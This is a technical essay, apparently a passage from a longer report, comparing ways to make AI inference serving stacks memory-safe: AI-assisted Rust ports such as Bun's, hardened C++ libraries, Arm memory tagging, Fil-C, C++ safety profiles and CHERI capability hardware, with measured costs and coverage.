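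In 2025 memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of all Android flaws for the first time. Google had reported a fall from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, against an industry norm of 70%. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, to a projected 36 for 2024, so the lower share doesn't just reflect an increase in other flaws. The decline isn't due to Rust alone. Much of Android's new code is in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, and Google was hardening its old C and C++ at the same time.

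People often argue for Rust by citing the figure that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs. That figure describes large products written mainly in C and C++. In an inference server like vLLM, the share is about 9%. The 70% figure is probably a better guide to the GPU driver, the firmware and the operating system.

### Why old code has fewer flaws

Google's explanation for the fall in Android's flaws depends on the age of code. Most memory-safety flaws are in new or recently changed code, and the density of flaws falls roughly exponentially as the code gets older:

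density(t) = density(0) × e^(−t/L),

where *t* is the age of the code and *L* is the average time a flaw survives. With *L* at 2.5 years, five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A 2022 study of open-source projects, which Google cites, found longer survival times. They imply a 3.4-fold difference and an *L* of about 4.1 years.

By these figures, writing 100,000 lines of new code in Rust avoids between 3.4 and 7.4 times as many flaws as rewriting 100,000 lines of five-year-old C++ in Rust. It also takes much less extra work, since the team has to write the new code anyway.

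Google simulated a codebase that doubles every six years and takes ten years to switch its new code to memory-safe languages. In the simulation, the number of memory-safety flaws fell even though the amount of code in unsafe languages kept growing. Google therefore decided against rewriting everything and invested in tools that let Rust and C++ call each other.

Some old code is still worth replacing, despite the averages. A parser for untrusted files may be easy for attackers to reach, however old it is. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has replaced its PNG, JSON and web font parsers with Rust versions. The JPEG 2000 decoder involved in vLLM's video flaw is a similar case.

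Vulnerability density falls as code ages because people find flaws and fix them, so a neglected library may stay as dangerous as it was when new. The survival times also date from before AI agents could search old code cheaply, so they may no longer hold.

The rule is a reason to focus on new code in a project that changes as fast as vLLM. But much of vLLM's new compiled code is GPU kernels, for which Rust is still experimental.

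### What a port costs with AI agents

The argument for leaving old code alone also depends on the cost of rewriting it, which AI agents have greatly reduced. In May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port Bun to Rust from Zig, which, like C, uses manual memory management. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The port took 11 days from start to merge, with about 64 agents running at the peak, and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so the company had an interest in a good result.

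The agents translated the code file by file and kept its structure. Before they started, Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to matching Zig patterns with Rust ones, and agents drew up a table of lifetimes for the program's data structures. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust and two others, which saw only the changes, looked for mistakes. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Rust version. The tests make more than a million checks, and the port had to pass all of them on six platforms.

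GitHub's port of the software that runs its Copilot agents took longer but cost less. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the port took three and a half months, about $120,000 in AI costs and roughly three weeks of Toub's time. Toub's colleagues also reviewed code and built parts of the system. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the port.

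The AI cost about 31 cents per line of Zig for Bun and 15 cents per line of Rust for GitHub, compared with a 2024 industry estimate of $1,000 a line. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the AI costs exclude engineers' time, test machines and work after the merge. But even if these cost nine times as much as the AI, Bun's port would have cost about $3 a line.

Unlike both of these projects, many live systems lack thorough tests. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes porting the service through which customers and the company's own apps reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core request path in about a week. Showing that it behaved like the Python version was harder, because customers often rely on quirks that no test covers. The engineers used the existing service as the standard, and teams of agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

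Most of these ports did little for memory safety, because the old code was in Python or TypeScript, where memory errors are already rare. Anthropic wanted to use less processor time per request, and GitHub wanted software that other programs could embed. Microsoft's port of its Copilot Cowork runtime also started from Python (Jaloza, 2026, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*).

Google's rewrite of giflib, a small C library that reads GIF images, is a more useful precedent for a serving stack. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help rewrite the library in Rust and reduce memory-safety flaws. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the Rust version was as fast as the original, but the AI translation still needed human oversight. Differential fuzzing gives both versions the same unusual inputs and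 compares their outputs, so it can find mistakes that an ordinary test suite misses.

### Regressions and leftover unsafe code

Bun's port from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), all of which the developers have fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always evaluates the expression inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of release builds. One expression inside an assertion also updated a data structure, so the release build silently skipped the update.

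In another regression, Rust's bounds checks stopped the program at an off-by-one error carried over from the Zig code. The error was at the end of an array, and no real project had reached it before the port accidentally lowered the limit on the number of file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Large projects then hit it. Bun's developers had compiled the Zig version for macOS and Linux without bounds checks, so the same error in those builds would have written past the end of the array.

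The port also had benefits. Version 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig version, many of them memory leaks and crashes, and runs 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's tests.

Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used AI to port a JavaScript parser and bytecode generator from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust, with identical output and no regressions. The developer steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, which seems more careful than Sumner's method. The lack of regressions is weak evidence that this method is safer, because at the regression rate of Bun's Rust version, which has about 780,000 lines, a 25,000-line port would have none about 54% of the time.

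Bun's port left a lot of unsafe Rust. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that developers could convert about 9,300 of them to safe code and that the other 4,000 or so would have to stay, mostly because Bun calls C and C++ libraries. The audit also found safe functions that could trigger undefined behaviour. By July there were still about 13,000 unsafe blocks, although 78% were only one line long.

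About 4% of Bun's code is unsafe Rust, roughly the same share as in Android. Bun may not match Android's good record, though, because agents translated its unsafe code from a program with manual memory management. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* argues that translation was the easier part and that checking or removing the unsafe blocks may take much longer. Bun's developers have since completed 11 rounds of AI security review and run fuzzers on their parsers around the clock. A fair estimate of the port's cost should include that work.

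Less is public about the quality of GitHub's code. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) summarises the project's cost and methods but gives no count of regressions or unsafe blocks. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that no human read all 800,000 lines.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wants to automate such translations and get better Rust out of them. Its TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust), which is still at the research stage, aims for code of the quality that a skilled Rust developer would write. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a system in which ordinary software decides what to translate and where to put it, and a language model only does the translation. Intel's engineers designed it around questions such as how to test a half-translated program and whether to produce idiomatic Rust directly or clean it up later.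 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, is funding a three-year PhD project on automating C to Rust translation (Rudra, 2026, *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*), so it evidently doesn't think Bun's port settled these questions either.

### Where serving stacks already use Rust

| Layer | Rust in use or under test | Main languages otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface and routing | Anthropic's Messages API, NVIDIA Dynamo, SGLang's and vLLM's routers, vLLM's experimental front end | Python |
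| Tokenizer | Hugging Face's Tokenizers library | C++ |
| Model files | safetensors | C++, Python |
| Scheduler and KV cache | Smaller servers such as mistral.rs | Python, C++ |
| Model code and tensor library | Very little | Python, C++ |
| GPU kernels | Experiments | CUDA, Triton |
| Driver, firmware and operating system | A few Linux drivers | C, C++ |

A router decides which copy of a model should handle each request. It manages many connections at once and does no GPU work, so it is an easy component to write in Rust.

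The safetensors format probably does more for security than any other entry in the table. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, created it to replace model files in Python's pickle format, which can run code when opened. A safetensors file contains a header that lists each tensor's type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The Rust library checks that each tensor's shape matches the amount of data supplied, because mismatches of this kind have caused trouble in other model readers. Most of this protection comes from the format's design, and a careful Python library could provide it too.

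None of these Rust components replaces the compiled code behind vLLM's five memory flaws. To get Android's results in its serving stack, a company would have to start with the image and video decoders, the C++ tensor code and the driver. The decoders, which receive data directly from customers, are the easiest to replace because they are small and have clear inputs and outputs. Drivers are much harder, but Vander Stoep reports that Google is working with Arm and Collabora, a software consultancy, on a Rust GPU driver that runs in the operating system's kernel.

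## Measured cost and coverage of hardened C++

Most of the compiled code in a serving stack is C or C++, and much of it will probably stay that way for years. Developers can still recompile it with extra checks, change how it allocates memory, or confine the parts that attackers can reach most easily. Bounds checking in the standard library has the lowest overhead of these measures, slowing Google's services by 0.3% on average.

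### Bounds checks in the standard library

C++ programmers often keep arrays in standard-library containers such as `std::vector`, which store their own length. An ordinary build doesn't check the index in `v[i]` against that length, but a hardened library does, and it stops the program if the index is out of range. LLVM, the open-source project behind the Clang compiler and the libc++ library, provides several levels of checking. It recommends "fast" mode for most projects, which includes only security-critical checks that run in constant time and add little overhead.

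Hardened libc++ also checks types such as `std::optional`, which holds either one value or nothing. *Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale* (Dionne, Rebert and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an example of a basic type whose ordinary use can lead to undefined behaviour.

The library can check an access only if the code goes through one of its own types.

```cpp
int from_vector(const std::vector<int>& v, size_t i) { return v[i]; }  // checked
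int from_pointer(const int* p, size_t i)             { return p[i]; }  // not checked
```

The earlier `store` example would still overflow, because it uses a plain array. With `std::array` instead, the program would stop.

Google has turned these bounds checks on by default across its server software, including parts of Search, Gmail and YouTube. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports an average slowdown of 0.30%. The compiler can remove many checks that it proves redundant, and fixing one unnecessary check in the library cut the average slowdown from 0.35% to 0.30%. Yasuda (2025) writes in *Safety at Scale* that Google's engineers had expected bounds checks to be too slow for production.

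One compiler setting turns the checks on, but Google's rollout took about two years, from test builds in late 2022 to all of its infrastructure in 2024. Yasuda reports roughly 1,000 bugs at each of three stages (tests, pre-production and production), while Google's post gives a total of just over 1,000. By Yasuda's figures, a company that enabled the checks only in tests would miss most of the bugs. Google expects the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year, and they have already disrupted an internal attack exercise.

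Google also reports 30% fewer segmentation faults, which are crashes caused by invalid memory accesses, but this before-and-after comparison has no control group. Some of the missing crashes may still happen without being counted as segmentation faults, because a failed bounds check can stop a program without causing one. The slowdown figure is more convincing because it comes from production services, though an average over roughly 100,000 services can hide a few that slowed down a lot. Google exempted a handful of performance-critical code paths, where people review the unchecked accesses.

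### Bounds for bare pointers

Clang can also check bare pointers if programmers tell it how much memory each one covers. Apple's `-fbounds-safety` extension does this for C.

```c
void clear(int* __counted_by(n) buf, size_t n) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i <= n; ++i)   // mistake: should be i < n
        buf[i] = 0;                   // the program stops when i reaches n
}
```

Programmers mostly annotate the pointers that pass between functions, while local pointers carry their bounds automatically. For C++, Apple uses a compiler warning that rejects arithmetic on bare pointers. Programmers then switch to `std::span`, which combines a pointer with a length, and the hardened library checks each access.

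Coughlin (2025), in *Eliminating Entire Classes of Memory Safety Vulnerabilities in C and C++*, puts the conversion of C code at about one hour per 2,000 lines. C++ written in the style of C takes about twice as long, while Apple's engineers convert modern C++ at more than 30,000 lines an hour. At those rates, converting a 200,000-line inference runtime would take between about 7 and 200 hours. If an engineer costs $150 an hour, the conversion would cost between half a cent and 15 cents a line.

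These rates come from the company that built the tools, and they are for people working without today's AI agents. Porting Bun to Rust with AI agents cost 31 cents a line, excluding engineers' time, so rewriting C-style code is no longer vastly more expensive than annotating it. But annotations keep the existing program and its binary interface, so a team can adopt them one file at a time.

### Stale pointers and data races

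Bounds checks don't stop a program from using memory that it has already freed. In Google's analysis of memory-safety exploits that attackers used between 2014 and 2023, 40% relied on spatial errors (out-of-bounds accesses). Google couldn't classify another 11%. Even if all of those were spatial too, bounds checks wouldn't address about half of the exploits.

A reference-counted pointer keeps an object alive by counting the pointers to it. Apple uses these pointers in WebKit, its browser engine, and a checker rejects code that holds an uncounted pointer across a call that might free the object. Apple has adopted this rule in millions of lines of code. Yasuda notes that the overhead of run-time protection against stale pointers has fallen substantially but is still several times that of bounds checking.

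Typed allocators take less effort. They keep different types of object in separate regions of memory, so a stale pointer to text is unlikely to end up pointing to a table of function addresses. Apple has deployed them across hundreds of millions of lines of code. They make it harder for an attacker to run their own code, but they don't protect customers' data very well. In the earlier stale-pointer example, both customers' tokens were stored as integer arrays, so a typed allocator could still give B the memory that A's old pointer refers to.

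A compiler can find some simple cases of stale pointers. Google annotated its core C++ libraries to show when a function's result depends on one of its arguments, and Clang then reports code that destroys the argument too early. Google fixed about 1,000 existing violations and turned the warnings into errors. Yasuda estimates that this analysis would have prevented about 17% of the use-after-free errors that Google detected in production. The analysis adds no run-time overhead, but the version Yasuda describes examines only one statement at a time, so it misses a pointer that becomes stale a few lines later.

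Data races, in which two threads access the same memory at once and at least one writes to it, are harder still to prevent. Coughlin says Apple has no strong ideas for eliminating them from C or C++ and recommends a thread-safe language instead.

### How often a memory tag catches an error

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) gives every 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag. The allocator chooses a tag for each allocation and stores the same tag in unused bits of the pointer. The processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's tag on every access and, in synchronous mode, blocks the access if they differ. An asynchronous mode is often faster but reports the error only after the access.

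If the allocator always gives neighbouring allocations different tags, the processor always catches an overflow from one into the next. It can miss an access through a stale pointer, because the memory's new tag may match the old one. With random tags of *w* bits, the chances are as follows.

```text
one bad access is caught:                    1 − 2^(−w)
at least one of n attempts goes unnoticed:   1 − (1 − 2^(−w))^n
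```

A 4-bit tag catches 93.75% of bad accesses. If each attempt is checked against a new random tag, an attacker has a 51% chance of success within 11 attempts and a 95% chance within 47. An 8-bit tag would catch 99.6% of bad accesses, and the attacker would need 178 attempts for a better than 50% chance of success.

On average, an attacker crashes the program 15 times before getting past a 4-bit tag. Such crashes would alert a phone's owner or a server's operator, but a server that restarts automatically gives the attacker more attempts. Taking the server offline after the third tag error lowers the chance of a break-in to 18%, but it also lets the attacker shut down the service with three requests.

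*Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (Kaushik, Madhav et al., 2025) cites Microsoft's analysis of its own memory-safety flaws. About 13% were overflows into neighbouring memory, which tagging can stop every time. Another 53% were stale pointers or accesses to more distant memory, which tagging has a 15/16 chance of stopping on each attempt. Tagging would therefore stop a first attempt on about 63% of the flaws (13 + 53 × 15/16), but it would dependably stop a persistent attacker on only the 13%. An attacker who can learn the tags has an even better chance of success than one who simply keeps trying.

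Apple's version combines tags with typed allocators and is designed to keep the tags secret, even from attacks that exploit the processor's predictions of which instructions come next. In tests described in Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the company's own attack team tried to rebuild real exploit chains and could not restore any of them, even by substituting new flaws. The tests cover expensive spyware, a demanding standard, but Apple chose them and gives no figure for the slowdown. The security firm Calif has since reported kernel memory corruption on Apple's M5 chip despite this protection.

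### The measured cost of tagging

*ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (Noh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the performance of memory tagging on Google, Ampere and Apple processors. Kaushik and colleagues at Ampere tested the company's server processor with all 192 cores busy. The results below are for synchronous mode. SPEC is a standard set of processor-heavy programs.

| Processor | Test | Cost of tag checking |
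|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 8, fastest core | SPEC 2006 | 56% slower on average, 6.64 times as slow at worst |
| AmpereOne | SPEC 2006 | 10% slower on average, 43% at worst |
| AmpereOne | Four server programs, after a Linux fix | Less than 13% slower |
| AmpereOne, all cores busy | SPEC 2017 | 7.6% less work done on average, 30% at worst |
| Apple M5 | SPEC 2017 | 2% slower on average, 29% in one multi-core test |

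Memcached, a program that caches data for websites, was up to 40% slower until Noh and colleagues changed Linux to stop the processor from checking the operating system's own untagged memory. This reduced the slowdown to about 5%. When they generated the load on a separate machine, as in a typical cloud deployment, they found no significant slowdown for Memcached or the web server Nginx.

Average slowdowns don't reliably predict how much memory tagging will slow inference on a CPU. One small numerical program, which repeatedly updates a grid of numbers, ran 8.8 times slower on AmpereOne with tagging. Noh and colleagues traced the slowdown to the way the processor passes recently stored values to later instructions. Ampere confirmed the problem and says its next generation of processors fixes it. Until then, an operator should measure how much tagging slows the tensor code before using it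 in production.

AmpereOne's designers require software either to keep tagged memory away from PCIe devices, which include most server GPUs, or to preserve the tags itself. The buffers that carry prompts and images to the GPU would therefore usually have no tags, and CPU tags don't cover the GPU's own memory. A program that divides up one large block of memory itself also gets little protection unless its developers tag each piece separately. Memory tagging isn't available yet on x86 servers, but Evangelista's *ChkTag* describes a common specification that Intel and AMD are preparing.

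### Confining an attack

Control-flow integrity limits what an attacker can do after corrupting memory. Before the program jumps to an address read from memory, the processor or code inserted by the compiler checks that the destination is legitimate. This blocks many attacks that overwrite a return address or a function pointer. It doesn't stop an attacker from reading or changing ordinary data, which includes prompts and model weights.

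Sandboxing confines a risky library so that its bugs can't affect the rest of the program. Firefox sandboxes its XML parser using a compiler that adds checks to keep the parser within a dedicated region of memory. A hijacked parser could still alter its output after Firefox had checked it, so Firefox needs to copy the output before checking it. Noh and colleagues report that copying everything caused a 10% slowdown, which was too slow to deploy. They propose tagging the output instead, because the sandboxed parser can't use tagged pointers.

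Running the library in a separate process gives a similar boundary and needs no special compiler. An image decoder suits this because it takes one file and returns a block of pixels. A one-megapixel colour image is about 3 MB, so copying it at 10 GB a second takes about 0.3 milliseconds. vLLM already loads images in its front-end process, away from the weights, but that process also handles every customer's prompts. A dedicated decoder process would not need access to prompts, weights or the network. The receiving process would still have to treat the decoder's messages as hostile. vLLM and LMCache lacked this precaution when they sent pickle data between parts of their servers.

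### Fil-C

Fil-C is a compiler that checks every C or C++ operation that could break memory safety, so its protection is deterministic for both spatial and temporal errors. Each pointer has a hidden record of the memory it may access. *Fil-C* (Alden, 2025) reports that the project's documentation compares this design to a software version of CHERI. A garbage collector prevents freed memory from being reused while any pointer to it remains, and Fil-C guarantees that using such a pointer stops the program.

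According to its documentation, Fil-C makes most programs run about four times slower. Data structures that contain pointers take up twice as much memory. Alden compiled Bash, a command-line shell, with Fil-C and noticed no slowdown, but Bash spends most of its time waiting for other programs. Many existing programs, including the standard Python interpreter, need few or no changes.

Code compiled with Fil-C can't link with code from other compilers and can make only limited calls to unsafe code. NVIDIA distributes its main CUDA libraries as compiled binaries, so developers can't simply rebuild a GPU worker with Fil-C. They could compile an image decoder with it and run that in a separate process. Decoding that normally takes 10 milliseconds would take about 40, which many operators would accept for a library with a history of memory flaws.

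### What the checks would cost an inference server

None of these measurements comes from an inference server, so the overhead there has to be estimated. Suppose one step of generating text takes 5 milliseconds on the GPU and 1 millisecond on the CPU, and the GPU has to wait for the CPU.

| Measure | Slowdown of CPU work | Time added per step | Whole step slower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened libc++ | 0.3% | 0.003 ms | 0.05% |
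| Memory tagging | 13% | 0.13 ms | 2.2% |
| Fil-C, if it could be linked | 4 times as slow | 3 ms | 50% |

A server that overlaps CPU and GPU work could hide the two smaller delays completely. On a fleet that costs $10 million a year, a 0.05% slowdown would cost $5,000 a year. The libc++ figure may not apply exactly to PyTorch, because its Linux builds normally use the GNU standard library, which has its own hardening mode.

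Checks on model loading add even less relative overhead. A model file may list several thousand tensors, and a hundred comparisons for each would take about a millisecond in total, while loading the weights takes seconds or minutes.

Checking every memory access could slow the program considerably when the model runs on the CPU, as it often does with llama.cpp, because most of the time then goes into short loops that multiply and add numbers. The programmer can often check once before the loop instead.

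```cpp
float dot(std::span<const float> a, std::span<const float> b) {
    if (a.size() != b.size()) std::abort();    // one check per call
    const float *p = a.data(), *q = b.data();
    float sum = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < a.size(); ++i)
        sum += p[i] * q[i];                    // exempt from bounds checks
    return sum;
}
```

For two spans of 4,096 numbers, this replaces 8,192 bounds checks with one comparison. The loop is still safe if both spans have the right length, so a reviewer needs to examine only a few lines.

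### Partial protection now or a rewrite later

The main objection to hardening is that it only partly prevents stale-pointer bugs and data races, while safe Rust prevents both. Supporters of hardening reply that it protects code nobody has time to rewrite. Google took two years to harden its whole fleet, but a team with one inference server could probably turn on library checks and fix the resulting crashes within weeks.

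A rough comparison favours hardening as the first step. For the same 200,000-line runtime, annotating C-style code would cost about $30,000, while a Rust rewrite would cost $600,000 at $3 a line, the rough estimate for Bun's port including engineers' time. If bounds checks stop 40% of memory-safety exploits and a rewrite stops 99%, hardening removes about eight times as much memory-safety risk per dollar. But it leaves most of the risk, which only the more expensive options remove. The 40% figure comes from attacks on other kinds of software and holds only if the checks cover every spatial error.

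Hardening would have helped with only some of vLLM's five recorded memory flaws. Two were in GPU kernels, which these CPU measures don't protect. Bounds annotations or a separate process would have helped with the flaw in the image decoder. The most direct remedy for the two PyTorch flaws was to validate the tensors before using them.

### Safety profiles and Safe C++

The C++ standards committee has argued for years about how to make the language safer. The Safe C++ proposal would add Rust-style ownership rules and lifetime annotations. Profiles, which C++'s creator Bjarne Stroustrup champions, would instead let programmers opt into sets of restrictions. *Profiles are coming* (Davidson, 2026) defines a profile as a set of rules that compilers can enforce consistently to achieve a particular guarantee.

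Supporters of Safe C++ can point to Rust as evidence that ownership rules prevent temporal errors, but Yasuda notes that Rust's limits on references conflict with the design of existing C++ programs. Profiles should be easier to adopt gradually, but they can guarantee temporal safety only if their restrictions give the compiler enough information about lifetimes.

In November 2024 the C++ committee's language evolution group adopted design principles that oppose "viral annotations". Mond (2024), in *The two factions of C++*, interprets this as ruling out the lifetime annotations that Safe C++ depends on. Profiles weren't ready either, and in February 2025 the committee decided to pursue a separate paper on language safety instead of including them in C++26 (WG21, 2025). Safe C++ still had some support that summer, when *Summer WG21 Meeting; trip report* (2025) listed a paper called "Making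 Safe C++ Happen".

The C++ committee now actively supports profiles. According to Sutter's *Trip report: June 2026 ISO C++ standards meeting*, the committee's safety group decided to write a profiles specification for C++29, or to publish it separately if it misses that deadline. The committee is also reviewing a catalogue of the language's undefined behaviour, case by case. Sutter, a former chair of the committee, writes that a guarantee against memory-safety bugs is a serious goal but "we're not there yet".

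C++26 makes smaller improvements by giving uninitialised local variables defined behaviour and including a hardened standard library. The blog post *C++26* (2026) explains that the library is the first use of contracts, a new feature for stating what must be true when a function starts or ends. Contracts were the main reason C++26 failed its first international approval ballot. Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done (again)!*, reports that the committee kept them in November and voted 111 to 9 to resubmit the standard. The committee also added a way to mark a contract so that the program stops if the condition is false, whatever the build settings. Developers of inference servers don't have to wait for the second ballot, because the major C++ standard libraries already include their own hardening modes.

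## Trials of CHERI capability hardware

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) makes the processor check the bounds of every pointer. Researchers at Cambridge and SRI International have developed it for more than a decade, and Arm has built a prototype called Morello. Programmers have ported four database systems to Morello by changing about one line in 5,000. But no company yet sells a CHERI processor that could run a GPU server.

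### What a capability contains

On a 64-bit CHERI processor, a capability takes up 128 bits plus a hidden one-bit validity tag, which records whether the capability is genuine. Half of the 128 bits hold the address. The other half hold the bounds, a type and the permissions, such as whether the program may read, write or execute the memory.

Storing both bounds in full makes pointers much bigger, and an early version of CHERI used 256 bits for each pointer. An address and its bounds usually share their leading digits, so the current format stores those digits once and keeps the rest of each bound in a rounded form similar to floating-point numbers. Bounds on a small block are exact to the byte, while those on a large block may be rounded, much as 1,234,567 becomes 1.23 million. Memory allocators therefore leave padding around large blocks so that the rounded bounds don't overlap a neighbouring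 block.

Software can't set the tag itself. The draft CHERI standard from RISC-V International (2024), which maintains the open RISC-V instruction set, specifies how programs get valid capabilities. At start-up the software receives one or more root capabilities, which typically cover all of memory. It makes every other capability from an existing one, using instructions that can narrow the bounds or remove permissions but can never do the reverse. An attempt to widen the bounds produces a capability without a tag, as does an ordinary write over any byte of a stored capability. Any attempt to access memory through an untagged capability causes an exception, which would have stopped llama.cpp's RPC flaw.

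### How an overflow becomes a trap

Suppose the buffer in the earlier `store` example starts at address 0x10000 and a request has 600 tokens.

```text
base = 0x10000
top  = 0x10800      (512 integers × 4 bytes = 2,048 = 0x800)

i = 511   writes 0x107FC to 0x107FF   inside the bounds    allowed
i = 512   writes 0x10800 to 0x10803   outside the bounds   trap
```

An ordinary processor keeps writing at `i = 512` and overwrites the next 352 bytes, which may include the function's return address. On CHERI, the compiler creates a capability for the buffer with the bounds shown above, so the 513th write causes an exception and the operating system normally ends the program.

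By default the bounds cover a whole object, not each field within it. If the buffer were in a structure that also held a customer's account number, the overflow could change that number without a trap. Compilers can narrow the bounds to each field, but this breaks some existing programs, so programmers have to turn it on.

### Freed memory

Bounds alone don't stop a program from using a stale pointer, so CHERI systems revoke pointers to freed memory. When a program frees a block, the allocator puts it in quarantine. The system later scans the program's memory and registers and clears the tag of every capability that points into a quarantined block. The allocator can reuse the block only after this scan.

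In the earlier stale-pointer example, customer A's old pointer could still read A's own tokens until the scan, but never customer B's, because B can't get the block until the pointer has stopped working.

Early versions of revocation paused the whole program during the scan. Newer ones scan while the program runs and pause it only briefly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, point out that revocation doesn't cover variables on the stack or global data. CheriBSD, the CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, offers revocation to ordinary programs but doesn't use it in its own kernel. Kernels allocate and free memory very often, for example for every network packet, and Li and colleagues aren't sure a practical revocation scheme for kernels is possible.

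### Compartments within one process

A program can reach only the memory it has capabilities for, so programmers can divide a process into compartments by giving each part a different set of capabilities. *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities* (2023) describes how this works on Morello. When one compartment calls another, it lends a capability for only the data the other needs. The call goes through a small trusted routine called the switcher, for which each compartment holds a sealed capability. Compartments can't alter this capability or use it to read memory, and they can unseal it only by jumping to a fixed instruction in the switcher.

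An inference server could confine its image decoder this way, without the copying that a separate process usually needs. The decoder would receive one capability to read the compressed file and another to write the pixels.

### What the proofs cover

All of this works only if no sequence of instructions can widen a capability. Testers can try only some sequences, so Cambridge researchers and their partners have used the proof assistant Isabelle to check the rule for all of them, first on an older CHERI instruction set based on MIPS and then on Morello's. They proved that code, however malicious, can't gain access beyond what its existing capabilities allow until control passes to another compartment or the operating system.

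The proofs take the design of the instruction set out of the trusted base, which still includes the formal model of the instruction set, the chip's circuits, the compiler, the allocator and the operating system. Software can also undermine the protection by handing out capabilities that are too broad. Li and colleagues found a macro in the CheriBSD kernel that returns a capability for all of physical memory. An attacker who reached that code could misuse the capability without breaking any rule that the proofs cover.

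### How much code has to change

Most C and C++ code needs only recompiling. The usual problem is code that keeps a pointer in an ordinary integer.

```c
unsigned long a = (unsigned long)p;   // keeps only the address
uintptr_t     b = (uintptr_t)p;       // keeps the whole capability
```

On CHERI hardware, code that converts a pointer to an ordinary integer and back gets a pointer without a valid tag, and the program fails when it tries to access memory through it. Programs also fail if they assume that a pointer is 8 bytes long.

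Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, tried to port six database systems to Morello. Like a company porting someone else's inference server, they were working with programs they don't maintain. The shares below are calculated from the lines they added.

| Program | Lines of C and C++ | Lines added | Share | Average slowdown |
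|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 281,000 | 140 | 0.050% | 5% |
| LevelDB | 93,000 | 12 | 0.013% | 53% |
| SQLite | 404,000 | 35 | 0.009% | Too small to measure |
| LadyBugDB | 370,000 | 55 | 0.015% | Negligible |
| DuckDB | 986,000 | Port incomplete | – | – |
| MySQL | 4,070,000 | Port failed | – | – |

The low shares come only from the successful ports, and the two unsuccessful ones were of the largest programs. DuckDB ran only simple queries. MySQL depends on the cryptography library OpenSSL, and Meignan--Masson and colleagues report that OpenSSL had no version for programs that use capabilities throughout. Such programs can't link directly to ordinary compiled libraries, so developers have to recompile every library they use. For a GPU server, that includes NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which are an obstacle for Fil-C too. CHERI has a hybrid mode that mixes ordinary pointers and capabilities,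 but it protects only the pointers that programmers mark.

They also couldn't get C++ exceptions to work in their builds. PyTorch uses exceptions to report errors, so the same problem would stop a port of an inference server until someone fixed it.

Some developers also save effort when porting software by accepting weaker protection. The team porting SQLite let the program's pointers cover the records that its allocator keeps next to each block of memory, instead of redesigning the allocator. Programs that divide up one large region of memory themselves, as inference software often does, also need extra work to narrow the capability for each piece. Memory tagging requires extra work for such programs too.

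Operating systems take longer to convert, but converting one is still much less work than rewriting it. According to Li and colleagues, converting the FreeBSD kernel to use capabilities throughout took seven months, although it already had some support for them. Device drivers often needed changes to only a couple of lines.

### The share of past flaws that CHERI would have stopped

Microsoft and Li's team each went through old security flaws and judged whether CHERI would have blocked them.

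| Flaws examined | Blocked without revocation | Blocked with revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to Microsoft in 2019 | About 43% | Almost 70% |
| 439 flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels | 35% | 61% |
| 234 flaws in Linux device drivers | 38% | 70% |

The Microsoft figures in the table come from the Microsoft Security Response Center's *An armful of CHERIs* (2022) and assume other defences are also in place. In an earlier Microsoft paper, *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (2020), Joly, ElSherei and Amar estimated that CHERI, combined with other defences, would stop at least two thirds of memory-safety flaws. The 2022 figures probably also cover only memory-safety flaws, because Microsoft attributes only about 70% of all its flaws to memory safety, and CHERI doesn't stop every memory error. Joly and colleagues also wrote working exploits for a CHERI system running in an emulator, and concluded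 that stale pointers and confusion between types of object needed more work.

These results are judgements made on paper about known flaws, so they show roughly which kinds of mistake CHERI catches, not how well it would withstand attackers who had adapted to it. The driver result matters most for a serving stack, because part of the GPU driver runs in the operating system's kernel. Until kernels support revocation, the relevant figure is 38%, which Li and colleagues compare with 84% for drivers written in Rust.

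CHERI doesn't stop a program from reading memory before writing to it. If a new request receives a block of memory that still holds another customer's prompt, the capability for that block is valid, so the program can read the prompt. Clearing memory when the program allocates it prevents this on any processor.

CHERI would probably have turned three of vLLM's five recorded memory flaws into crashes, but it would not have caught the two in GPU kernels.

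### The dispute over Morello's slowdown

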